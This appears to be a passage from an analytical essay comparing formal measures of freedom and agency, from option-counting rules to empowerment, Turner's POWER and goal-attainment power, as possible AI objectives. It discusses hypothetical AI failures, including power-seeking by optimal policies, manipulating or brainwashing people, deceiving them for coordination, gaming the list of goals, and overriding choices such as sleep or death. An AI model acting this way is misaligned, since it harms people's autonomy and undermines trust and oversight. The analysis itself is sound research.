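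The measure that Bossert and colleagues favour does better. To calculate it, we repeatedly find the option closest to its nearest neighbour, record that distance and remove the option, until only one is left. If options tie, we compare their distances to the next-nearest neighbour. The sum of the recorded distances is the diversity of the set. For holidays of one and three weeks, the diversity is two weeks. Adding the two-week holiday raises it to three weeks, while adding the near-duplicate raises it by only two hours.

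The measure escapes van Hees's contradiction because a set that scores higher than another can end up tied with it when the same option is added to both. {1, 3} scores two weeks and {3, 4} scores one, but adding the two-week holiday brings both to three. Giving up part of even the revised independence axiom is a real concession, but it seems less strange than letting the order in which options are added decide the ranking.

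Suppose a panel rates the commuter's two buses as 1 apart, the bus and train as 4, the train and taxi as 5, the bus and motorway as 8, the bus and sewer as 9, and the motorway and sewer as 6. The sets with two members score 1, 4 and 5. In the set with the hazards, the motorway walk is removed first and adds 6, its distance from the sewer. The bus and sewer add 9, for a total of 15.

The results depend on the panel, because the options themselves don't determine how far apart they are. For the grouping rule, Bossert and colleagues suggest using objective judgement or social norms to settle whether two options are similar. Their distance measure demands more, since the panel has to make sense of claims like "the train is four times as different from the red bus as the blue bus is". It also produces a result most commuters wouldn't want, because the sewer is so unlike a bus that it helps its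 set win by a wide margin.

### Options that nobody wants

The economist Amartya Sen objected to counting options because adding terrible ones to a set hardly adds any freedom worth having. In an example Foster bases on Sen's, one person's options are great, terrific and wonderful, and another's are bad, awful and dismal. Each has three options, so they count as equally free under the cardinality rule.

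Economists usually judge a set by its best option, because a person with settled preferences will choose it. Suppose one commuter cares about comfort and ranks the taxi first, then the train, then the buses. Another is thrifty and ranks the buses first, then the train, then the taxi. Both prefer the red bus slightly to the blue one because its stop is nearer, and both rank the motorway second to last and the sewer last. By this measure, the train and taxi give the first commuter the most freedom, the red bus and train come second, and the other two sets tie. For the thrifty commuter, the three sets with the red bus tie for first, and the train and taxi come last.

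The best-option rule handles the sewer example, but it gives no value to any option except the best one. Foster imagines Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under the rule, she would be just as free if civil engineering were the only career open to her. The economist Clemens Puppe proved that the difficulty is general. If a ranking based on preferences meets even a very mild condition for valuing choice, then either the ranking is discontinuous, so that tiny changes in the options can make it jump, or the preferences themselves have gaps.

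Foster's solution is to suppose that Jill doesn't yet know what she will want. If she might end up preferring teaching, having it available is worth something to her, even if she goes into engineering. In *On Preference and Freedom*, Pattanaik and Xu (1998) made a related proposal that uses all the preferences a reasonable person might have. One of their rules compares two sets by counting certain options in each. An option counts if some reasonable person would choose it from its own set and some reasonable person, perhaps a different one, would choose it over everything in the other set.

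Suppose the comfort-lover and the thrifty commuter have the only two reasonable preferences. The bus and train score 2 against any of the other sets, because each suits somebody. So do the train and taxi, since the thrifty commuter would take the train if there were no bus. The two buses score 1, because nobody would pick the blue one, and the set with the hazards also scores 1. This ranking seems sensible, since near-duplicates and hazards don't raise a set's score.

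Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, study a similar rule. They call an option essential in a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. To compare two sets, you pool their members, find the essential options in the pool, and see which set contains more of them. This becomes the cardinality rule if every option is always essential, and the best-option rule if each set has only one essential option.

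The definition is circular as it stands, because you need to know how much freedom sets offer before you can tell which options are essential. One way out is to say that an option is essential when somebody with a reasonable preference would choose it. In the commuter's case, this produces an odd result:

- Pool the two buses with the train and taxi. The thrifty commuter takes the red bus and the comfort-lover takes the taxi. Each set has one essential option, so they tie.
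- Pool the bus and train with the train and taxi. The same two options are essential, so these sets also tie.
- Pool the bus and train with the two buses. Now the red bus and the train are essential, and the bus and train win by 2 to 1.

The bus and train tie with a set that ties with the two buses, yet they rank above the two buses. This happens because the train is a good compromise that nobody chooses when both the bus and the taxi are available. Puppe and Xu proved that the rule is transitive only when a single ordering, possibly with many ties, determines which options are essential. They also give a case where the ranking forms a cycle, with each of three sets ranked as offering more freedom than the next. An AI that followed this ranking could move someone around the cycle forever and count every step as an increase in their agency.

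Foster avoids circles by counting all the options, inside or outside the set, that the set makes unnecessary. An option is unnecessary if, whichever reasonable preference the person turns out to have, the set contains something at least as good. Of the six ways of travelling, the set of bus and train makes all but the taxi unnecessary, so it scores 5, while the other sets all score 4. This measure again becomes the best-option rule if only one preference is possible. If we have no idea what the person might want, so that every conceivable preference is possible, it becomes the cardinality rule, which just counts the options in the set.

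However, Foster's count for a set also depends on options outside it. Suppose the city paints ten more buses in new colours, and both commuters rank them just below the blue one. None of the commuter's four sets has changed, but every set with the red bus gains 10 points because it makes the new buses unnecessary. The set with the train and taxi stays on 4, because the thrifty commuter prefers any bus to the train. It drops from joint second to a distant last.

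A more basic objection is that preferences may be the wrong basis for measuring agency. Van Hees thinks that they matter for the value of freedom but not for how much of it someone has. If an AI measured people's agency by how well their best option satisfied them, it could increase their measured agency by lowering their standards. Using a list of the preferences of reasonable people in general prevents this, because changing one person's mind doesn't change the list. But somebody has to write the list, and one written for humans would leave out much of what a fish or a superintelligence might choose.

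### One walk or a thousand

All of these rules start from a list of options, and it isn't obvious what should count as one option. Suppose a prison yard has a path that forks ten times. You could count a prisoner's walk as one option or as 2^10 = 1,024 different walks. If a free person has 50 careers and hobbies to choose from, the prisoner has less freedom by the first count and about twenty times as much by the second. Taking the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as some measures of control do, would shrink the gap, but we would still have to decide which states to count as different.

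Grouping similar walks doesn't solve the problem, because the number of groups depends on how close two walks must be to count as similar. Suppose a field has a thousand parallel paths, each a metre from the next. If paths in the same group can be at most 10 metres apart, you need 91 groups. If the limit is 100 metres, you need 10.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner hoped to avoid these choices by describing actions purely by the physical objects, places and times they involve. Waving to a friend and waving to a taxi could then be the same action. In a 1983 essay, he proposed measuring a person's freedom as the number of actions they are free to do, divided by the total of those actions and the ones other people prevent. If others prevent 30 actions out of 100, the person is 70% free.

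This fraction suits Steiner's subject, how far people restrict each other, but it measures scope poorly. A fish free to do 7 actions out of 10 would score the same as a human free to do 700 out of 1,000. Steiner also argued that freedom is a matter of controlling physical things, so whatever freedom one person loses, another gains. If so, an AI couldn't increase total freedom but only decide who has it. This is difficult to accept, because two people who get stuck in a doorway have both lost the option of going through, and nobody seems to have gained it.

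Ian Carter developed the physical approach further in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He saw that counting actions one by one misses which actions a person can do together. With £10, you can buy a £10 book or a £10 meal. With £20, you can buy either or both. Carter therefore counts combinations of actions, which gives three combinations with £10 (the book, the meal or neither) and four with £20. To keep the number of possible movements finite, he divides space and time into small units of equal size. Smaller units raise everyone's totals, so the method works only if comparisons between people stay roughly the same as the units shrink.

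Carter also denies that diversity matters separately to how much freedom someone has, as van Hees notes. A physical count can still favour a train over a second bus if the train makes more movements possible. Suppose you distinguish the commuter's journeys only by where the commuter's body goes. Suppose also that each bus has 40 seats, the train has 400 and the taxi has 3, and that there are 5,000 paths along the motorway and 1,000 through the sewer. Then the two buses offer 80 journeys, the bus and train 440, the train and taxi 403, and the bus, motorway and sewer 6,040.

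Charles Taylor had already argued in 1979 that freedom depends on how important people's options are, not how many they have. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. On a typical day, traffic lights might have stopped more actions in London than the ban on worship stopped in Tirana, because people drive more often than they go to church. Albania might then count as freer if freedom were measured by number alone, which Taylor thought was absurd because religion is central to many people's lives and waiting at a junction is a minor inconvenience.

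A defender of counting can answer that the ban prevents far more actions than it seems to. It rules out praying, preaching, teaching and publishing at every place and time, while a red light delays a few movements for a minute. Carter's deeper reply is that freedom is valuable partly because we don't know which options will turn out to matter. Similarly, you can say how much money someone has without knowing what it will buy.

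These replies explain why a count might track something important, but they don't guarantee that it will. Suppose a government bans all religion and also opens a vast desert to walkers. If the desert is large enough, the number of physically possible actions goes up. Carter could consistently say that people have gained freedom overall but lost a particular freedom that mattered more. But an AI whose goal was to maximize his measure would still ban religion in exchange for opening the desert.

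### How the rules rank the four sets

The table gives each set's position, with "=" for a tie.

| Rule | Two buses | Bus and train | Train and taxi | Bus and hazards | What the rule needs besides the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2= | 2= | 2= | 1 | Nothing more |
| Groups of similar options | 4 | 2= | 2= | 1 | Which pairs are similar |
| Distances | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A number for every pair |
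| Best option (comfort-lover) | 3= | 2 | 1 | 3= | The commuter's preferences |
| Best option (thrifty) | 1= | 1= | 4 | 1= | The commuter's preferences |
| Reasonable preferences | 3= | 1= | 1= | 3= | A list of reasonable preferences |
| Essential options | Lose to bus and train | Beat two buses, and bus and hazards | Tie with all | Lose to bus and train | A judgement of what is essential |
| Foster's count | 2= | 1 | 2= | 2= | Reasonable preferences and a list of everything available |
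| Physical journeys | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | The units of space and time |

Only two comparisons hold under every rule. The bus and train never rank below the two buses, and neither do the bus and hazards. An AI that acted only when all the rules agreed would be hard to fault, but it would have no basis for acting in most cases, including whether the commuter should get a taxi or a sewer.

The rules that rank the sewer's set first don't depend on anyone's preferences. To avoid that ranking, designers have to tell the AI something about what people want, or what is worth wanting. Soareverix hoped that agency would be an easier target than goodness. With these measures, it is easier only if designers can supply that information without first working out what is good.

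## Measuring control over the future

The rules for counting options all start from a list of things a person could do now, and they assume the person could do each one for certain. Real actions don't always work this way. Suppose a lift has four buttons. If two of them lead to the same floor, counting buttons overstates what the rider can do. If the lift sometimes stops at the wrong floor, pressing a button doesn't guarantee where the rider will end up. The floors may also differ in what the rider can do next. If one has a single room and another has a corridor with seven doors, each counts as one option, even though the first leaves the rider with no further choices and the second leaves seven.

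### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, which deals with all three problems. Drawing on the theory of communication, they treated the world as a noisy telephone line, with an agent's actions as the message sent and a later state of the world as the message received. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the actions can carry into that later state.

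Calculating it takes a measure of uncertainty. If the possible results have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, their uncertainty, or *entropy*, is:

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and four equally likely results have 2 bits. The *mutual information* between actions and results is the entropy of the results minus the entropy that remains once you know the action. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, since someone who always presses the same button tells you nothing by pressing it. The *channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any mix of actions can produce. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains it as the maximum rate at which a noisy line can reliably transmit information. So:

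empowerment = the maximum, over all mixes of actions, of H(later state) − H(later state, once the action is known)

Three lifts show how this works.

- Four buttons, four floors. Knowing the button removes all uncertainty about the floor. If the rider presses each button equally often, the floors have 2 bits of entropy, so empowerment is 2 bits.
- Four buttons, three floors. The last two buttons both lead to the third floor. Pressing all four equally often gives the floors probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which is 1.5 bits. Pressing the first two a third of the time each and the last two a sixth of the time each makes the floors equally likely. This raises the figure to its maximum, log2 3, or 1.58 bits.
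- Two buttons, with errors. The lift goes to the other floor 10% of the time. Pressing both buttons equally often gives 1 bit of entropy. Once you know the button, a 90:10 gamble remains, which has 0.47 bits. Empowerment is 0.53 bits.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log2 N bits. The maximum is only a way of rating the rider's position, so the rider doesn't have to press the buttons in the proportions that produce it. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction that Polani co-wrote, points out that even an agent trying to become more empowered would follow a different pattern of actions.

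Over a longer period, each "action" is a sequence of actions. In the 2005 version, the agent fixes the sequence in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) contrasts this with a later version, due to Capdepuy, in which the agent can respond to what it observes. Suppose a building has two doors, and each morning someone unlocks one of them at random. A visitor who must commit to a door beforehand gets in half the time, and their actions can carry only 0.32 bits about whether they end up inside. A visitor who can look first gets in whenever they want to, so their actions can carry a full bit.

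Any measure of control should give zero to something that moves without choosing. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, checked this with a simulated system that changed over time but had only one available action. Its empowerment was 0 bits over one, two and three steps. Any such system has zero empowerment, because when only one sequence of actions is possible, knowing which one occurred can't reduce anyone's uncertainty. For example, a passenger strapped into a roller coaster has zero empowerment for the length of the ride.

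The same paper shows that a modelling error can make an agent seem to have control it lacks. In another simulated system, an outside schedule set the next state and the agent's actions had no effect. Empowerment was 0 bits when Tsiokos modelled the schedule as part of the environment, and 1 bit when he wrongly modelled it as the agent's action. An observer would make the same mistake by thinking that a pedestrian controlled the lights at a crossing where the button does nothing. Measuring empowerment therefore can't identify the agents in a chunk of matter, because someone has to decide first what counts as an action.

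### Power as an average over goals

Empowerment makes no mention of what the agent might want. Turner and colleagues proposed a measure that does, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), and wrote its name in capitals, POWER, to separate it from the everyday word. A goal here is a *reward function*, which gives every state a number. For each goal, you work out the best total reward the agent could expect from its present position, counting later rewards for less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Then you average over many possible goals:

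POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (best achievable value − reward of the present state)

The formula subtracts the present state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose a rider stays permanently on the floor they reach, and each floor's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. POWER is then the average reward of the floor the rider ends up on. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so four floors give 0.8 and three give 0.75. With the unreliable lift, the better of two floors averages 2/3 and the worse 1/3, which gives 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63. A rider with one button has no choice, but their POWER is still 0.5 because that is the average reward of a single floor.

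Turner and colleagues asked whether AI systems would tend to seek power. They found that, across a wide range of goals, keeping options open tends to increase POWER and to be the best policy. They assume an agent that always finds the best policy, which is a reasonable worst case for a dangerous AI but a poor description of people.

### Goals a person can reliably achieve

In 2026, Heitzig and Potham derived a measure called *goal-attainment power*, which replaces the perfect chooser with a model of how a person would actually behave if they had a given goal. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted, such as all the states in which they are on the second floor. The derivation has two stages.

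The first stage gives each goal a capability between 0 and 1. Capability is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if it can't come about. Otherwise, it is a discount factor times the average capability at the next step, given how the person, other people and the AI will act. The result is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. Six axioms constrain this formula but don't fully determine it. Under them, for example, only the probabilities of different futures matter, and capability now depends only on the distribution of capabilities at the next step. Heitzig and Potham prove that the axioms require averaging some increasing function of capability over the next states. They use the simplest such function, which they call a pragmatic choice.

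In the second stage, a single score combines the capabilities:

goal-attainment power = log2 (sum over goals of capability^ζ), with ζ greater than 1

Here the axioms do force the form, one part at a time.

- The sum. The score treats all goals alike and rises with each capability. If a goal has the same capability in two situations, it doesn't affect which of them ranks higher. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then shows that the score must depend on a sum, with one term for each goal. Adding an unreachable goal must change nothing, so its term is zero.
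- The exponent. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so each term has to grow faster and faster as capability rises. Discounting every capability by the same factor must never reverse a ranking. Only powers, negative powers and logarithms have this property, and the last two have no value at zero. That leaves capability^ζ, with ζ above 1.
- The logarithm. Suppose someone uses two unconnected lifts, and their goals are pairs of floors. The chance of attaining a pair is the product of the separate chances, so the sum for pairs is the product of the two sums. If power is to add up across unconnected situations, the score must turn products into sums, as a logarithm does.

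For the unreliable lift, take the two floors as the goals and suppose the rider always presses the right button. Each capability is 0.9 if delay doesn't matter. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and the score is log2 1.62, or 0.70 bits. Heitzig and Potham require some discounting, and a factor of 0.99 would lower the score to 0.67 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) allows the case without discounting. Two such lifts score 1.39 bits, twice as much as one, because the score is logarithmic.

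Heitzig and Potham defended the exponent in 2025 by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses that have different pairs of outcomes. With an exponent of 1, the sums are 2 × 1 and 4 × 1/2, so the two choices tie. With an exponent of 2, the second sum falls to 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the choice between certain outcomes scores 1 bit and the choice between coin tosses scores 0. The later paper argues for exactly 2 on grounds of symmetry, since someone who can choose any of k outcomes then has log2 k bits, and someone who gets one of the k at random, whatever they do, has −log2 k.

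The preference for reliability disadvantages people with unusual ambitions. Raising a goal's chances from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the sum, while raising another goal's chances from zero to 30% adds only 0.09, though the improvement is three times as large. An AI following this score would favor making people more reliable at things they can nearly always do over making possible things they have never been able to do.

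The table compares the three measures, using the same assumptions.

| Lift | Empowerment | POWER | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, four floors | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Four buttons, three floors | 1.58 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| Two buttons, 10% errors | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Two buttons, random floor | 0 | 0.50 | −1 |
| One button, one floor | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Four buttons, all mislabelled | 2 | 0.80 | Below any number |

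In the last row, every button is mislabelled and the rider trusts the labels. Every goal fails, so the sum is zero and its logarithm has no finite value. Heitzig and Potham normally avoid this by requiring every state, including the present one, to satisfy some possible goal. Their behaviour model can also include mistakes, so adding options to a very long menu can lower the score. Their full objective combines everyone's scores in a way that favours people with little power.

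### The case for empowering others

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which Soareverix's post links to, proposes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and only needs to empower people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence. So agents with very different goals will all start by seeking empowerment.
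2. Some approximation to empowerment is therefore a useful built-in motive for a powerful AI.
3. A powerful AI will learn a model of the world that includes itself and other agents.
4. An AI that can estimate its own empowerment can then estimate other people's too. A selfish AI and an altruistic one differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximise.
5. People's long-term goals also depend on empowerment, so the altruistic AI would serve those goals without having to know what they are.

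In the early tests that Cannell cites, Franzmeyer and colleagues gave an assistant in a small grid world the aim of increasing the number of states another agent could reach. The assistant opened a door for the other agent and got out of its way, though it had no information about that agent's rewards. In a game of tag, assistants with a similar aim protected their leader better than assistants that had learned directly from the leader's success.

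One commenter objected that premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the conclusion in step 4 still false. Another doubted that an AI would learn a robust concept of empowerment from human examples. This commenter had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle as much as possible, and expected an AI to have the same trouble with futures unlike anything in its training. The objection matters for anyone who, like Soareverix, wants to include animals. Cannell answered that the AI's designers would build in the objective, so the AI wouldn't need to learn it as a concept. He also accepts an unwelcome consequence of step 1, which is that selfish and altruistic AIs would make similar plans at first, so people would find it hard to tell them apart by their behaviour.

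The argument depends most on step 5. Turner and colleagues proved their result for agents that gather options and then use them for their own goals. An AI whose final goal is someone else's empowerment has no reason of its own to want the options used.

### How far ahead to look

An agent's empowerment can vary considerably with the number of steps ahead over which it is measured. Tsiokos compared two versions of a simulated agent that moves left or right around a ring. In one version, the length of a move depended on a clock, so "left then right" could end somewhere different from "right then left". Over one step, both versions had a median empowerment of 1.05 bits. Over two steps, the version with the clock had 1.66 bits and the other had 1.12. In the grid-world tests, an assistant that didn't look far enough ahead blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel because the tunnel offered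 few immediate options, although it led to a large reward.

Looking further ahead creates the opposite problem. Suppose your savings double every year, and the number of things you could buy doubles with them. Waiting a year always adds one bit to your empowerment, so an AI that maximised it would advise you every year to wait another year, until you died. The commenter Charlie Steiner made the general objection that such an AI would oppose your using your power for anything, since that might reduce it.

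Cannell agrees that empowerment favours saving and suggests two remedies. Designers could make the AI discount the future about as much as people do, or they could add a learned model of people's short-term values. Discounting changes how soon the AI tries to give you options, but it doesn't give the AI any reason to let you use them. Eating a good meal, for example, doesn't increase your options at any point in the future. The proposal therefore depends mainly on the learned values, which are the "almost" in the essay's title. Cannell thinks short-term values are much easier to learn than long-term ones, which may be true, but the proposal still needs a model of what people want.

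A commenter supported the objection with an experiment from the paper *Assistance via Empowerment*, in which an AI co-pilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the co-pilot gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, it hovered and wouldn't land, because a craft in the air can go to more places. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that on a real mission with limited fuel and years of life afterwards, landing safely would be the most empowering plan. This is a fair reply about landers, but it doesn't address the commenter's other example of protesters who have themselves tied to a tree in order to limit their own options.

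Goal-attainment power handles such cases better, because it takes the AI's own future behaviour into account. If the co-pilot would never let the pilot land, the pilot's capability to land is zero. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their AI might delay an irreversible step but would eventually obey. In one of their models, a person wants one of two things done and makes a mistake in 10% of their decisions, including decisions to confirm an order. If they don't confirm, the process starts again. Each decision, including each confirmation, takes one step of time, and each step multiplies capability by 0.99. The person's capability is then:

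- 0.891 if the AI obeys at once
- 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once
- 0.958 if it asks twice

So the AI asks once and then acts.

### What counts as a different future

An AI has to decide which later states count as different, and the score depends heavily on this choice. The 2005 definition is based on the information that reaches the agent's own senses. Cannell points out that an agent could then score very well by looking in a mirror, or by typing text into a program that repeats it back. He recommends measuring effects on the state of the world instead. This removes the mirror trick but doesn't settle how finely to describe the world. Researchers often choose a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does.

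In the prison yard with 1,024 possible walks, the prisoner has 10 bits of control if the sensor records the whole route. If the sensor records only the final position and every walk ends at the same gate, the prisoner has 0 bits.

Describing states in more detail can lower goal-attainment power without changing empowerment. Suppose a rider can reliably choose between two floors, which gives 1 bit on both measures. Then suppose the description also records which of two songs happens to be playing in the lift. Empowerment stays at 1 bit, because the rider's choice carries no information about the song. But if every state is a separate goal, there are now four goals, each with a 50% chance, and goal-attainment power falls to log2(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits, even though the rider can still choose either floor as reliably as before.

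The obvious remedy is to define goals more broadly. If the goals are "first floor, whatever the song" and "second floor, whatever the song", the score returns to 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham preferred broad goals in 2025 for a similar reason. In their 2026 paper, they note that somebody could distort or manipulate the list of goals, for example by including many minor variations of one goal. As an alternative, they suggest that every state could be a goal, but then the song affects the score again. Neither paper gives a general rule for how finely to divide goals, and economists had no such rule for options either.

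### Control that serves no goal

Suppose a lift serves only one floor but has a display on which the rider can set 1,024 patterns. Even if nobody cares about the display, the rider has 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 bits in a lift that serves four floors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. An AI that maximised empowerment could choose an interface that controls irrelevant details over one that lets a person achieve every goal they might have.

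Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that control can be relevant to a person's goals without helping to achieve them. When every button in a lift has the wrong label, the rider's choice of button still determines the floor, and an observer could work out which floor the rider wanted from where they ended up. The researchers call this *goal revelation* and prove that empowerment is always at least as large. In the mislabelled lift, both are 2 bits, but no rider reaches the floor they want. In random simulated environments that excluded both kinds of failure, the three scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

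A commenter on Cannell's essay imagined a more extreme version, in which an AI encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would determine the future, but they would have no idea how to bring about one they liked. Cannell had already raised a similar difficulty. Typing the right string of characters today would give you billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation treats the money as nearly yours. He suggests counting only the outputs that a realistic model of the person could work out.

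Goal-attainment power already includes this remedy, because someone who can't work out what the box does will rarely attain a goal by using it. It also ignores the display if no goal on the list mentions it. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw up the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without data on any particular person. The protection depends on the quality of that list, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI rewarded for goal attainment could also game the choice of goals. They don't claim that any of the three scores is a safe objective on its own.

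### Sleep and death

Soareverix worried that an agency-maximiser might forbid sleep. That depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a person makes one two-way decision an hour, which goes wrong 10% of the time when they are tired and 1% of the time after eight hours' sleep. Each decision carries 0.53 bits when they are tired and 0.92 bits when they are rested. Over the next eight hours, staying awake gives 4.2 bits and sleeping gives none. Over 24 hours, staying awake gives 12.7 bits and sleeping first gives 14.7. The AI would let the person sleep if it planned more than about 19 hours ahead.

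No horizon does the same when a person wants to die. The commenter JenniferRM imagined deciding to die after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. Cannell admitted that an AI devoted to her empowerment would never want her to give up, but added that by then she might be too powerful for that to matter. An AI that aimed to empower humanity as a whole might also tolerate some suicides.

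He then argued that preventing suicide is the right result anyway. In his example, a cosmic ray gives a happy man called Bob a tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to stop him from killing himself. Even afterwards, he would probably choose to have the despair removed if he could. This is a good argument for treating Bob, but it doesn't apply to someone who isn't ill and has thought about the decision for years. Another commenter noted that several countries have legalised euthanasia. JenniferRM also pointed out that if the AI maximises her empowerment, it will oppose any choice that lowers it, however slightly, and not just the choice to die.

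Goal-attainment power can include dying among a person's possible goals, but this helps less than it seems to, because death ends all the person's later power, which the full objective also counts. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI would provide the means of self-harm only if it thought the person most probably wouldn't use them, so people who wanted to die wouldn't get that option. One commenter proposed a rule that the AI may never act on people without their permission. Such a rule might work, but it limits what the AI can do to increase agency and isn't part of any of these measures.

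### Manipulation that leaves options intact

Maximising any of these measures could still lead an AI to manipulate people, although Soareverix expected an agency-maximiser to avoid this because manipulation reduces people's agency. Empowerment depends on what a person's actions could bring about, so an action still counts after an AI persuades them never to take it. Goal-attainment power adds up a person's capabilities over all the goals on the list, whichever goal they have. If an AI talks a painter into wanting to be an accountant, and both careers are as attainable as before, the score doesn't change.

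In some cases the score would go up. A commenter asked Cannell to compare an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone with one that spends Monday brainwashing them to be hungrier for power. Either way, the person controls more from Tuesday onwards, and the commenter couldn't see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell replied that an AI cleverer than humans could generate wealth more effectively by itself. He also argued that the AI must preserve the person's identity, because otherwise it would be empowering somebody else.

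The first reply depends on brainwashing being the less efficient method, but Cannell says elsewhere in the essay that using clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment looks like an easy gain. Steiner answered the second by saying that an AI would treat identity as a constraint to satisfy while it changed everything else, looking for the most power-hungry person who still passed the test for being you.

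Goal-attainment power penalises some deception, since people who believe false labels attain fewer goals. But it can also reward deception. Suppose two neighbours would each help repair a bridge if they expected the other to help, but each expects the other to stay at home. If an AI told each of them that the other had already agreed, both would turn up, the bridge would open, and both could attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might create false beliefs in situations like this, and suggest penalising it for any gap between what people expect of each other and what its own model predicts. The penalty might not apply in the bridge case, because once each neighbour believes the AI, its model also predicts that both will come.

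## How agency changes with intelligence

The riders in the comparison of these measures had different lifts, but nearly all were equally good at pressing buttons. To see what intelligence adds, we can keep the lift the same and change the rider. The two riders need the same body, money, legal rights and neighbours, because a difference in any of these could explain why one gets more done.

Greater intelligence brings greater agency almost by definition, because someone who is better at finding and carrying out means to many goals will usually attain more of them from a given starting point. But intelligence covers many situations, and agency depends on the one the agent is in. A physicist may be more intelligent than a fisherman and still be less able to get anything done in a small boat in a storm. There are also situations in which intelligence doesn't help at all.

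### Permitted, believed and exercisable control

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish three kinds of empowerment. Objective empowerment is the control an agent could have in principle, given how the world really responds to its actions. Subjective empowerment is the control it believes it has. True empowerment is the control it can actually exercise. Plainer names for them are permitted, believed and exercisable control.

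Suppose a guest wrongly thinks his room is locked. The world permits him to stay or leave, which is 1 bit of control. He believes he has none, and since he won't try the handle, he can't exercise any either. A gambler who blows on his dice makes the opposite mistake of believing he has control that the world doesn't permit. Believed control can be higher or lower than permitted control, but exercisable control can never be higher than permitted control.

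Wilson and colleagues work in active inference, a neuroscience theory in which agents act both to get what they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. Their example is an agent in a T-shaped maze. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and the other arm gives a shock. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a sign that points to the cheese. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave.

- At the start, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. It has three actions, but left and right lead to the same gamble, so they count as one.
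- In either arm, it has 0 bits, because it will see the same thing whatever it does.
- After reading the sign, it has log2 3, or 1.58 bits, because its three actions now have three different predictable results.

In any particular maze, the world already permits 1.58 bits of control before the agent reads the sign, because someone who knew where the cheese was would have that much from the start. Reading the sign lets the agent use that control. (The published figures don't show this gap, because the researchers gave the agent correct beliefs about the odds and averaged over both arrangements.) Intelligence helps an agent work out that the sign is worth visiting and what it means. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its options open, since a very clever agent that liked seeing the same thing repeatedly might rush into an arm, just as one that reasoned badly might.

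The size of the gain depends on how one describes the maze. In a standard software version, the agent also observes its own position, so every action has a distinct result from the start and reading the sign adds nothing to empowerment.

Wilson and colleagues don't have a working definition of exercisable control, but they do discuss "actual" empowerment, which counts only the actions that an agent's preferences leave open. A footballer in front of an open goal could kick the ball anywhere, but if she wants to score, she will kick it in one direction, so her actual empowerment is small. An agent that loves cheese and reasons perfectly always has an actual empowerment of zero. Actual empowerment can't be what we mean by agency, because it would make the best reasoners the least free.

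Goal-attainment power is a better candidate because it doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. The table shows it for a rider who may want either of two floors, with an exponent of 2 and no discounting for delay.

| Lift with two buttons | Rider who presses the right button 80% of the time | Rider who always does |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0.36 bits | 1 bit |
| Goes to the wrong floor 10% of the time | 0.13 bits | 0.70 bits |
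| Goes to a random floor | −1 bit | −1 bit |

For each floor, one button is best, and no rider can do better than to press it every time. This sets an upper limit on exercisable control, and a more intelligent rider gets closer to it. In the last lift, both buttons give the same odds, so every rider is already at the limit and more intelligence would not increase their control.

### How many options a chooser can use

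Empowerment in its original form takes the best use of every action for granted, so an AI that maximised it would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham show that an AI using their score would stop at a certain number, which depends on how reliably the person chooses. The derivation is short:

1. Suppose each of k options fulfils a different goal. Let b be the chooser's reliability. The chance of picking an option is proportional to e^b if it is the one they want, and to 1 if it isn't. There are k − 1 unwanted options, so they get what they want with probability p = e^b/(e^b + k − 1). If b is zero, they are guessing.
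2. With a reliability exponent of z, their power is log2(k × p^z).
3. One more option raises this through k, in proportion to 1/k, and lowers it through p, in proportion to z/(e^b + k − 1). Power peaks when the two are equal, which happens when e^b + k − 1 = zk. So the best menu has about (e^b − 1)/(z − 1) options.

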